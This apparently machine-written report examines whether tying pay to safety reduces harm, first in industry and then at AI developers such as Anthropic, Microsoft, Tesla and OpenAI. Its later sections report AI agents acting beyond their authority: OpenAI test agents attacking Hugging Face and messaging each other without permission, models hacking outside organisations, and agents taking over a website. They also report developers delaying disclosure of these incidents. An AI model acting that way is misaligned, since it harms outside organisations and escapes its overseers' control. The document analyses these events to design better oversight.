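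Ofwat could fix this by taking away a tenth of the bonus for each serious incident. Halving the average number of incidents from seven would then be worth about £140,000 to the director. But a director whose company had caused one serious incident would keep 90% of the bonus, which ministers would find hard to defend.

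## Whether safety-linked pay reduces harm

California's and Britain's laws are based on the assumption that executives who stand to lose money over accidents will prevent more of them. There is little evidence for this. Published studies comparing deaths or major accidents at companies with and without safety-linked executive pay are hard to find. A few studies link such pay to fewer injuries, and better studies link pay tied to environmental targets to less pollution. Research using the most reliable safety records is mostly about other kinds of pay.

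### Why simple comparisons mislead

Companies often adopt or strengthen safety pay after something has gone wrong, as Boeing did after its door-plug accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whatever the board does.

Suppose a site averages 10 injuries a year but has 16 in one year by bad luck. Luck alone would produce 16 or more in about one year in 20. The company adopts a safety bonus, and the next year the site has 10 injuries again. Injuries have fallen by 37.5% through what statisticians call regression to the mean, although the site is just as dangerous as before.

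In a company with 100 such sites, about five would have 16 or more injuries in any year, with an average of 17. If the company gave a safety bonus to the managers of those five sites, their injuries would drop by about 40% the following year even if the bonus had no effect.

To isolate the bonus's effect, a study needs to compare sites that got it after a bad year with sites that had an equally bad year and got no bonus. If both groups had 16 injuries in the bad year, the sites without the bonus would still return to about 10. If the bonus prevented 10% of injuries, the sites with it would average 9. The bonus would account for only the difference between 10 and 9, but someone looking only at the sites that got it would see a fall from 16 to 9, or 44%.

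A longer record reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Four years with 10 injuries each and one with 16 average 11.2 injuries a year, so a return to 10 would still look like an 11% improvement.

Business conditions also affect safety records. In American mining, a 1% rise in the price of a mineral was associated with 0.15% more serious injuries and deaths and 0.13% more safety and health violations, according to Safety+Health's *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says*. At that rate, a 30% fall in the price would mean roughly 4.5% fewer serious injuries and deaths. A mining company that introduced safety-linked pay at the top of a boom would probably see its record improve when the boom ended, even if the pay had no effect.

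Comparisons between companies can also mislead. *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019) found that about 57% of mining companies in the S&P 500 tied executive pay to social or environmental criteria, compared with 9% of retailers. Mining is more dangerous than retail, so a simple comparison would make such pay look harmful.

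Within an industry, the bias may instead make safety-linked pay look more effective than it is. SafeWork NSW's *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders* reports better safety outcomes at large Australian listed companies that took account of safety performance in executive pay, but also at those whose boards had a committee on social responsibility. Both may simply be signs of a board that takes safety seriously and also spends more on training and equipment.

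### What happened to pollution

Flammer and colleagues tried to deal with these problems by following the same companies over time. They collected 4,533 yearly observations from proxy statements from 2004 to 2013 and compared changes at companies that adopted social or environmental criteria with changes at those that didn't. They allowed for differences in size, profit, debt and the make-up of executive pay.

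Toxic emissions, weighted by how dangerous each chemical is, fell by 8.7% after companies adopted the pay criteria. They fell by about 13% where the criteria concerned the environment or local communities, and by 3% to 4% where the criteria concerned employees and customers or no particular group. These smaller falls could easily have been due to chance. Emissions also fell more where the criteria affected a larger share of total pay, though the average share was only 4.2%.

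The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because many of the companies released little or no toxic material. The researchers used the logarithm of one plus each company's emissions, so their estimate can be read as a percentage change only for large polluters. For a company at the sample's average value, the same estimate would mean a fall of about 36%.

A company might also tie executive pay to environmental criteria because it already plans to pollute less. To check for this, Flammer and colleagues used laws passed in Texas in 2006 and Nebraska in 2007 that let directors consider the interests of employees, communities and the environment. Companies incorporated in those states became 14.4% more likely to adopt the criteria, for reasons unrelated to their plans. Emissions again fell by an estimated 8.7%.

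This check relies on only two states, and the laws may have affected pollution directly by giving directors more freedom to spend money on reducing it. The researchers accept that objection for their results on social responsibility ratings, but it applies to emissions too.

They counted safety and injury rates among the pay criteria but did not measure injuries. The closest outcome they measured was a rating of how companies treated employees and customers, which did not rise significantly even where the criteria concerned those groups. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on environmental ratings.

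*Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023) covers a larger sample of 4,395 listed companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020. Including any ESG measure in executive pay was not significantly associated with a change in a company's carbon emissions. Including a carbon measure was associated with a significant fall in emissions, although only 172 companies had one. Safety measures, which 744 companies had, showed no significant link to carbon emissions or to any of three ESG ratings.

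Other ESG pay measures, such as safety bonuses, which wouldn't be expected to reduce carbon emissions, were not associated with lower emissions. This is a useful check, because if well-run companies simply tended to both adopt ESG pay and cut emissions, those measures should have been associated with lower emissions too. But a board may add a carbon target because the company has already decided to close a coal plant, and this check can't rule that out.

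The outcome data also have weaknesses. Companies disclosed their own emissions, and a data firm estimated the figures for those that didn't. Including carbon measures in pay was associated with a better score from one rating agency and a worse score from another. Cohen and colleagues call their evidence mainly descriptive and say the results on outcomes are not statistically strong.

They also cite a working paper by Carter, Pawliczek and Zhong, which found that ESG pay and ESG performance both increased after countries introduced shareholder votes on pay. This is a better test than most because the change came from outside the company. But shareholders who can vote on pay may also push for other improvements, which could explain some of the increase in performance.

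### What happened to injuries

*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, presented at an accounting conference in January 2022, is the most direct test of safety-linked pay. It found that companies had fewer injuries if executives' pay depended on workplace safety. They had more injuries if bonuses rose steeply with performance, which fits the theory that stronger rewards for profit draw effort away from safety. The conference abstract gives the direction of these links but not their size.

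Injuries were also less common where executives' wealth depended more on the share price. This is harder to reconcile with the earlier example of an executive who gained by postponing maintenance. Executives with large shareholdings may worry more about the eventual cost of accidents than the executive in that example did.

The study also examined American reforms that led companies to appoint boards with a majority of independent directors. Injuries rose at the companies that made the change, and those companies became less likely to use safety pay. Dropping safety pay may have contributed to the rise, but the new directors may also have demanded higher short-term profits, which could have increased injuries even if the bonus plan had stayed the same.

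The result for executives differs from that of one of the studies GAO reviewed, which found that rewarding workers for low injury rates had no effect on those rates. Both results could be right, since executives control budgets and staffing while workers mostly control their own behaviour. Alternatively, executives' bonuses may have reduced reports of injuries but not injuries themselves. A plan that prevents 5% of injuries and leads people to hide another 5% looks almost the same in the company's log as one that prevents 10%.

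*Rank and File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety (2025)* found lower injury rates at companies that gave stock options to ordinary employees. These options didn't depend on safety, so nobody lost an award by reporting an injury. Employees with options might still keep quiet to protect the share price, but the researchers tested this and concluded that fewer safety complaints couldn't explain the result. They think options help by encouraging employees to stay longer and cooperate more. The effect was stronger where workers changed jobs often.

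### Outcomes that are harder to distort

Deaths are the hardest outcome to hide, although a company can still leave contractors' deaths out of its count. Hospital records are also fairly reliable because the company doesn't write them, but a patient may not say that an injury happened at work. Studies that use either measure to test safety-linked executive pay are hard to find.

Regulators' findings are independent of a company's injury log only if inspectors don't use the log to decide which workplaces to inspect. When OSHA focuses on workplaces with high reported injury rates, a company that hides injuries may get fewer inspections and so fewer recorded violations. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting violations per inspection or by using data from random inspections.

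*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) examined another part of executive pay, the incentive to take risks that comes from holding equity. An option gains value when the share price is more volatile, because its owner benefits from a large rise but can't lose more than the option itself in a large fall. The study measured how much the value of each chief executive's holdings rose with volatility, known as vega. An increase of one standard deviation in vega was associated with 6.7% more workplace violations and 5.5% higher penalties. The 2022 conference study also found more injuries where vega was higher.

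Companies that take more risks may choose to pay in options, so this link alone doesn't show that options cause violations. Chircop and colleagues therefore studied what happened after a 2005 accounting rule made companies record options as an expense. Companies granted fewer options, and the number and severity of violations fell. The researchers argue that the rule was unlikely to have affected violations in any other way.

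The 2025 study of ordinary employees' options casts doubt on that argument because it used the same rule, which reduced options for chief executives and ordinary employees at once. If options make chief executives take more risks but make ordinary employees safer, the two effects would partly cancel out. Each study would have underestimated the effect it measured, so the overlap doesn't account for either result.

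The most reliable outcomes are the rarest, which makes small improvements hard to detect. Researchers need about 1,500 expected events in each group they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction at the usual 5% significance level. The table shows how many years of single-site data that would take, assuming events are independent.

| Outcome | Average per site | Site-years needed in each group |
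|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 10 a year | 150 |
| Deaths | 1 every 10 years | 15,000 |
| Disasters | 1 every 200 years | 300,000 |

American coal mines had 446 deaths between 2000 and 2014 but only five accidents that killed five or more people. Even records from the whole industry would therefore include far too few disasters to show whether a pay plan had reduced them by 10%.

### What an experiment could test

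An experiment avoids the problem of companies choosing their own pay plans. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* (Brahm et al., 2026) describes one that encouraged managers and workers at 12,761 small and medium-sized firms to cooperate on safety. Safety training increased, and accidents became less frequent and less severe. The fall in severity suggests that firms were not just hiding minor injuries, since that would normally raise the average severity of recorded injuries.

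The experiment didn't involve pay, but a company could test safety pay in a similar way. If it had 300 sites like those in the table, it could offer a safety bonus to half of the managers, chosen at random, and after a year use clinic records or outside audits to compare injuries at the two groups' sites.

Testing chief executives' pay would be much harder because each company has only one chief executive, and boards are unlikely to let researchers set the terms at random. New laws could help researchers measure the effect if governments applied them to some companies before others. The British ban on bonuses for water company executives began for all the English and Welsh companies at once, so researchers have no similar companies to compare them with.

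### What the results mean for catastrophic risk

In both large studies of environmental pay, emissions fell where pay depended on them or on something closely related, and there was little sign of improvement elsewhere. This is encouraging for a board that can measure what it wants to prevent. It also supports the earlier argument that paying for fewer everyday injuries does little to prevent explosions. But the emissions were mostly from normal operations, so even the strongest results don't concern accidents.

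Studies of financial incentives agree more closely than studies of safety pay. Ozel and Caskey found more injuries at companies that only just met profit forecasts, and the two studies of vega found more injuries and more violations where chief executives gained more from risk. This supports Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weaker financial incentives, although none of these studies compared weakening them with adding a safety bonus. The studies mostly measured everyday hazards, and none shows how often disasters happen under either kind of pay.

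Researchers could learn more about catastrophic risk by studying leaks and other early warnings. If every refinery had 399 releases a year, as Texas City did in 2002, four refineries with safety pay and four without would produce about 1,600 releases per group in one year, enough in principle to detect a 10% difference. In practice, refineries differ so much in age, size and record-keeping that a study would need many more of them, or several years of records from before and after each plan began. Researchers would also have to check that people hadn't stopped recording leaks once their bonuses depended on the count.

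## How AI developers pay their leaders, staff and safety overseers

Companies that build advanced AI pay their leaders mostly in shares, which usually depend on the leader staying at the company, raising its market value or reaching business goals. No large developer appears to tie a leader's pay to whether its AI is safe. Microsoft comes closest, because part of its executives' annual bonus depends on protecting its products from hackers. Anthropic has the most unusual arrangement. The trustees who choose most of its directors receive a fixed fee and may not own shares in the company.

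### Anthropic's executives

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 because they worried that OpenAI was not developing AI safely. The company, which makes the Claude models, kept its executives' pay private until October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives the 2025 pay figures.

| | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Daniela Amodei, president | Krishna Rao, finance chief |
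|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $654,167 | $654,167 | $706,250 |
| Restricted stock units | $9.26 million | $9.26 million | None |
| Options | $4.03 million | $4.03 million | None |
| Other | $4.01 million | $2.46 million | $14,000 |
| Total | $17.96 million | $16.41 million | $720,250 |

The "other" pay was mostly for bodyguards, home security and a share buyback. These items account for the total, so none of the three received an annual cash bonus, and Anthropic therefore had no bonus scorecard that could have included a safety measure.

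The stock units required the Amodeis to stay at the company and the registration statement for its initial public offering (IPO) to take effect. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that the executives' 2026 awards depend on the same two conditions, and that the company calls the IPO requirement a "performance" condition. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the share price, so since then the executives have only had to stay at the company.

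Neither condition concerns safety, and the IPO condition may briefly have worked against it. Until 18 November, holders of these units had a financial reason to avoid anything that might delay the IPO, including bad news about a model.

The table understates what the executives stand to gain. The company valued Dario Amodei's 1,717,000 stock units at $9.26 million when it granted them in June 2025. At $97.17, the closing price on the first day of trading, that many shares were worth about $167 million. Rao's reported pay looks modest because he received 14 million options when he joined in 2024, at an exercise price of $1.30. At the same closing price, the options he still held at the end of 2025 would be worth more than $1.3 billion if he stays long enough for all of them to vest. (Mint gives the grant as 1.4 million options, but the exercised and remaining options that Financial Express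 lists add up to 14 million.)

An executive who loses the job may keep much of this pay. Under agreements signed in October 2026, the co-founders can receive up to 24 months' salary after certain kinds of dismissal, and Rao up to 12 months', with faster vesting of some awards. According to Financial Express, Rao's contract covers dismissal "without cause", so a lot of money could depend on whether a safety failure counts as cause.

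Now that Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq, it must have a clawback policy. But the SEC's rule would not require it to recover any of the stock units described above, even if it had to correct its accounts. Those units depend on staying in the job and completing an IPO, and neither is a financial result. The company could adopt a broader policy that covers safety, as Boeing did.

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the compensation committee. He is also one of two members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Having him on both committees could make it easier to bring safety findings into pay decisions.

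Outside shareholders have little power over executive pay. The seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so if they vote together they can win any advisory vote on their own pay. But the trust elects four of the seven directors, so the co-founders can't choose most of the board.

### Why the founders' pay matters less than their shares

Dario Amodei owned about 245 million Anthropic shares at the end of September 2026, a figure that Financial Express says includes some options. At the closing price on the first day of trading, they were worth about $23.8 billion. If all of his 2025 pay had depended on safety, a decision that raised the share price by 0.1% would still have added more to the value of his shares than he could have lost in pay.

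Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares in the company to charity, which reduces their personal stake. If Amodei counted only the 20% he might keep, worth about $4.8 billion, a rise of about 0.4% in the share price would gain him as much as his annual pay. But a founder who cares about those charities may also want the pledged shares to rise, so the pledge doesn't necessarily make the share price less important to him.

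As with industrial executives, such large holdings discourage disasters that would destroy the company but do less to prevent harm to other people.

Anthropic's founders can't sell most of their shares immediately. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that they must wait up to 365 days, and most other existing holders up to 180. These lock-ups protect new investors from a rush of sales. Unlike deferred bank bonuses, the shares already belong to the founders, so the board can't cancel them after a failure.

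The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the offering price of $83, they received nearly $2 billion for about 1.4% of their combined holdings.

### Microsoft's security bonus

In May 2024, Microsoft said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress towards its security plans and milestones. A month earlier, a federal review board had concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate and that it could have prevented a 2023 intrusion, in which hackers linked to China broke into senior American officials' email accounts on Microsoft's systems.

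In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July, cybersecurity alone would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each leader's bonus.

According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), 70% of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus depends on growth and profitability goals set in advance. The other 30% depends on "operational performance", which directors assess in three categories. For other top executives, the split is 50/50. If cybersecurity makes up a third of the operational part, it determines 10% of Nadella's bonus and about 17% of theirs.

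Those weights are high compared with the median of 5% for a single ESG measure, but the cash bonus is a small part of the executives' pay. Nadella's bonus formula gave about $10.7 million for the financial year ending in June 2024. A tenth of that is about $1.1 million, or 1.4% of his total pay of $79.1 million.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the compensation committee to reduce his 2024 cash bonus because of the company's security failures, and the committee cut it to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose from $48.5 million the year before because his share awards had grown. The cut removed about 15% of the increase he would otherwise have received. Because he asked for the cut, it is unclear whether the committee would have made it otherwise.

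The committee scores cybersecurity by judgement, so it can consider how serious an intrusion could have been, but shareholders have to trust its assessment.

Cybersecurity also covers only part of AI safety. Good security can stop criminals from stealing a powerful model, but it doesn't show whether the model would ignore its instructions or help its ordinary users build a weapon.

### Elon Musk's milestones

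Elon Musk's awards at Tesla and SpaceX depend on milestones, but the published milestones reward growth. Tesla counts as an AI developer because it makes driving software and humanoid robots. In November 2025, its shareholders approved an award of about 424 million shares in 12 parts, each equal to roughly 1% of the company. To earn each part, Musk has to reach an operational goal and raise Tesla's market value to a set level, which ranges from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion.

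Some of the operational goals are profit targets. The others are to deliver 20 million vehicles, sign up 10 million active subscribers to Tesla's driving software, deliver a million robots and have a million robotaxis in commercial service. Safety affects these goals indirectly, because robotaxis that often crash would probably lose their permits and passengers. But Musk earns nothing extra for reducing crashes, and launching robotaxis faster helps him reach the robotaxi goal.

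The terms also list "covered events", such as wars, pandemics and changes in the law, after which the board can count some missed operational goals as met. If a government restricted robotaxis because Tesla's were crashing, the restriction would result partly from Musk's own decisions, but the board might still treat it as a covered event.

Tesla's response to losing an earlier award in court shows how a company can replace milestones with pay for staying. Musk reached every goal in a 2018 package, but a Delaware judge cancelled it in January 2024. She found that he had too much influence over the directors who approved it and that Tesla had not properly informed its shareholders. In August 2025, while Tesla was appealing, its board granted him 96 million shares, then worth about $29 billion, mainly on condition that he stay in a senior role for two years. Delaware's Supreme Court restored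 the 2018 package that December, and the terms of the 2025 grant prevent Musk from keeping both in full.

SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Mint reports that SpaceX paid him $54,080 in 2025 but has promised him shares with extra voting power if it reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and puts a million people on Mars. That value is more than four times what SpaceX was worth when it sold shares to the public in June 2026, about $1.77 trillion. Selling more AI services could help SpaceX reach that value, which gives Musk a reason to expand xAI quickly.

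### Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI

Reported pay reveals little about the incentives of other AI leaders. According to a comparison by Mint, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, was paid $10.9 million in 2025, including $8.8 million for his security. His pay was $213.9 million under another American measure, "compensation actually paid", which includes changes in the value of unvested shares. For Amazon's Andy Jassy, the two figures were $2.1 million and $13.2 million.

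Meta pays its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, a $1 salary and covers his security and travel costs. He owns about 13% of the company, so annual pay hardly matters to him.

In 2019, Facebook (now Meta) told employees that their bonuses would depend partly on progress on the major social issues facing the internet. This goal, like one to strengthen a company's safety culture, was too vague for anyone to prove it had been missed.

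OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has disclosed much less because it is a private company. A tax filing by its non-profit parent shows that its chief executive, Sam Altman, received $76,001 in 2023, and he has said that he owns no OpenAI shares. If so, a higher valuation doesn't make him richer the way it does other founders. He still has financial interests, though, because he has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI.

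| Leader | What their pay or awards depend on | Safety or security condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Staying at the company; completing the IPO | None reported |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Financial goals, share performance, assessed operations | Cybersecurity, about 10% of the cash bonus |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Market value, products delivered, profit | None reported |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Market value; a million people on Mars | None reported |
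| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Small salary; says he owns no shares | None reported |

### What staff have at stake

Engineers and researchers often notice a problem before executives do, and many of them also hold much of their wealth in company shares. Anthropic pays its staff partly in restricted stock units. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most of these units required four years' service and, like the executives' units, completion of the company's IPO.

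In June 2026, Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of expense to record for these units over about two years. That figure is generally based on the shares' value when granted, so they are probably worth much more now. After the IPO, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

OpenAI's employees also hold a lot of equity. In October 2025, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The *New York Times* reported that one 24-year-old researcher at Meta accepted a pay package of about $250 million over four years.

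Suppose an employee owns $5 million of shares and finds a flaw that would delay a new model by three months. If the delay would lower the share price by 4%, reporting the flaw would cost the employee $200,000. The employee may report it anyway, but a small safety bonus would do little to offset the loss.

A company can give employees votes that carry no financial stake. Anthropic planned to give staff other than the founders a class of stock with votes on a few matters but no economic rights, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

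### Should people who judge risk own shares?

AI developers employ people to test whether a model is dangerous. The argument for paying them in cash is that paying them in shares rewards them for finding no danger. Even without lying, an evaluator who holds shares might run one fewer test or give the model the benefit of the doubt on an unclear result.

Other industries already limit this conflict. An American accounting firm can't audit a listed company if anyone on the audit team owns shares in that company. British and EU rules require banks to pay their risk staff for meeting the objectives of their own jobs, regardless of how the business they check performs.

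The main argument for letting evaluators hold shares is that it makes their warnings more credible. An evaluator on a fixed salary loses little by raising a false alarm, and may even gain status from looking vigilant. An evaluator with $5 million of shares could lose money by warning that a model is dangerous, so other people have more reason to listen.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash reports all 100 but also raises false alarms about 90 safe models. An evaluator paid in shares wants to be sure before reporting a model, so reports only 50 of the dangerous ones but raises only nine false alarms.

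| | Paid in cash | Paid in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models reported | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| False alarms about safe models | 90 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 53% | 85% |
| Chance that an unreported model is dangerous | 0% | 5% |

Paying evaluators in shares makes their warnings more believable, but a lack of warnings becomes less reassuring. This is a serious drawback because a company normally releases a model when its evaluators have found nothing wrong. In this example, paying them in cash leads to 81 more false alarms and 50 fewer missed dangers, so cash is better if a missed danger does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. For a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, the ratio of those harms would be far higher.

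The figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how shares affect evaluators' reports. A warning's credibility also matters more when executives can ignore it, so the case for giving evaluators shares is weaker if their warnings automatically stop a release.

A recent resignation offers some support for both arguments. According to NDTV, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. Giving up the equity suggests that he was sincere, though not that he was right. His case also shows that the usual vesting terms make leaving expensive, which may have kept others with the same worries from resigning.

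OpenAI's former exit terms gave departing employees a financial reason not to criticise the company. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that they risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement that barred such criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign, although he said the equity at risk was about 85% of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose it helped bring attention to his warnings, but the threat had presumably kept others quiet. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would release former employees from the agreements.

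A developer could keep the recruiting advantage of shares while reducing the conflict of interest by paying evaluators in shares of a broad fund, or by letting their awards continue to vest after they leave. Fund shares would cost the company more cash, and the fund might still hold some AI shares. With continued vesting, evaluators would lose less money by resigning in protest, but they would still gain from a rise in the company's share price.

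Paying evaluators only in cash may make them harder to recruit when colleagues on other teams are getting rich from their shares. Outside evaluators avoid some of the problem. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations. But an outside group needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and may worry about losing that permission.

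### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic pays fixed cash amounts to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of its directors. Each trustee receives $400,000 a year, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives $25,000 more. According to Financial Express, their pay can't depend on Anthropic's profits or actions, and they may not buy or hold its shares. Anthropic says it pays trustees only for their time and service.

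The trustees' main power is to appoint and remove four of the seven directors. They don't evaluate risks or run the company. If those directors released a dangerous model to raise profits, the trustees could replace them without losing any money of their own. The trustees would also gain nothing from acting, so the arrangement relies on their judgement and sense of duty.

Trustees paid a fixed fee still have a financial interest. A trustee who wants to keep earning $400,000 a year may avoid conflict, or hesitate to take a step that could threaten the company paying the fee. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which gives the company some influence over who joins.

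Anthropic also pays for the trust's work. It gave the trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Five trustees, the intended number, would together earn about $1.5 million in that time, so most of the money was probably for other purposes. If the rest pays for staff and independent advice, it could matter more than the trustees' fees, because trustees who rely on executives for information may not notice a problem.

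The directors the trustees appoint do receive shares. Under a policy adopted in September 2026, directors who don't work for Anthropic get $100,000 in cash and, from 2027, stock awards worth $325,000 a year. More than three-quarters of their basic pay will then be in shares. The trustees can choose cautious directors, but those directors will have a financial reason to care about the share price when they decide whether to delay a model.

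### What AI rules say about pay

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the clearest AI rule on incentives for risk staff. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models should promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of this is that staff who assess and reduce risks have enough independence and have incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment.

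OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign.

The code doesn't specify what those incentives should be. A developer could pay its evaluators a fixed salary, or give them the same shares as everyone else and argue that strong managers protect the evaluators' independence. Bank rules are more specific because they identify the results that must not affect risk staff's pay. The code could include a similar rule without setting anyone's salary.

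American rules leave pay to the companies. Neither California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets conditions on pay. The California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a danger. That may stop a company from punishing an employee for a warning, but it doesn't compensate the employee if the warning lowers the value of their shares.

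Six technology chiefs signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Neither outlet mentions pay terms, so a company could adopt all three without changing how it pays its executives and evaluators.

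## What safety milestones in AI pay could measure and how they could fail

An AI developer's compensation committee could tie pay to incident counts, findings about dangerous abilities, completed safety projects, test scores or outside evaluators' opinions. The developer produces most of these results and usually decides what outsiders can see.

### Incident counts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, gives several figures that a bonus plan could use for this one event.

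| What the plan counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks on Hugging Face | 1 |
| Organisations affected, including OpenAI | At least 2 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | About 700 |
| Agents that exchanged messages without permission | About 1,200 |
| Individual actions in the attack | Over 17,000 |

OpenAI would meet a target that allowed one serious incident a year. A pay committee would learn more from the decisions people made before the incident. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the company's cyber tests but advised that it did not have to stop them. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

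The incident count also depends on how thoroughly a company looks. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before announcing on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents a year. One reviews all its records and finds nine, while the other checks a sample and finds three. A bonus for low incident counts would favour the second company, and executives at the first could cut their count from nine to three by checking a similar sample.

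A board could divide incidents by hours of use, as the recordable injury rate does. But if a company's agents had ten incidents in 100 million hours of work, a rate of 0.1 per million hours, the company could halve that rate by having them work another 100 million hours on routine customer tasks without incident.

Safety milestones can also fail when companies disclose incidents late. Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies during a security test in May 2026. KTVU reports that Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. A committee settling bonuses for a year that ended in June could have paid them before hearing of it. OpenAI agents also took over a German website from May onwards. The researchers who investigated said OpenAI appeared to know about the activity and never disclosed it, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call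 for AI development to slow down* (2026).

A plan can make honesty the cheaper choice by charging much more for a hidden incident than for a reported one. If executives lose R for an incident they report and H for one that outsiders discover, and the chance of discovery is q, then reporting costs less when

R < q × H

If a reported incident reduces an executive's pay by $200,000 and a hidden one has a 25% chance of being discovered, the deduction for a hidden incident must exceed $800,000 to make hiding it more costly on average than reporting it. The board would also need to hold the money long enough for outsiders to discover the incident.

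Victims' reports are a useful check because the developer doesn't write them. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack, and only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Reports to the government would include fewer incidents, because California requires developers to report only "critical" ones, and WYSO notes that the threshold is high.

### Capability threshold findings

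A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. The developer normally defines the threshold, tests the model and decides whether the model has crossed it. Executives whose pay depends on the model staying below the threshold therefore have a reason to define it loosely or test less thoroughly.

Paying executives to keep models below a risk threshold would penalise them for admitting that a model had crossed it. In September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its Preparedness Framework, which governs when it considers a model safe to release. It had already paused some of Astra's training and testing as the model approached that level. A bonus that fell when a model reached "critical" would have given OpenAI's executives a personal reason to resist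 the finding.

A better condition would require safeguards to be ready before a model crosses the threshold, and OpenAI would probably have failed to meet it. The company had said it would update the framework before any model became critical, and the existing version set out no safeguards for such models. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI designated Astra as critical without making the update, and argues that it was improvising its precautions. OpenAI had promised in August to revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

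Vague wording would make many other thresholds hard to enforce through pay. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published policies against 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several companies judged their risk relative to competitors, so an executive could meet such a condition because competitors had become less careful.

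If a committee tied pay to those scores, a company could raise its score by rewriting the document, because the scores are based on what companies write down, which may differ from what they do. A policy combining the best practices already found among the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median. It would be a much better policy, but the board would still need to know whether anyone followed it.

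The wording that pay depends on should stay fixed for the whole award period. If the company revises its framework, an independent reviewer could judge the result under both versions and apply the stricter one. The board would also have to specify in advance which policy pay depends on, since a company may have more than one. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy to comply with Californian and EU rules. It is weaker than the Preparedness Framework in several ways and applies mostly to models the company has released, leaving out many it uses internally.

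### Completed roadmap goals

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The company dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It also adopted a roadmap of public safety goals and grades its own progress toward them.

A roadmap suits milestone pay because each goal can have a date and a description of the finished work. But as with any list that a company writes and grades itself, executives can choose projects that are nearly finished, split an easy project into several goals, or mark a project complete when staff have written the procedure but nobody follows it.

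Some goals are easier to verify than others. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models and giving itself six extra weeks before it began training the next one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes several changes that could serve as pay goals:

- **A waiting period.** Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Auditors could check the dates easily, but the wait improves safety only if staff use it to examine the model.
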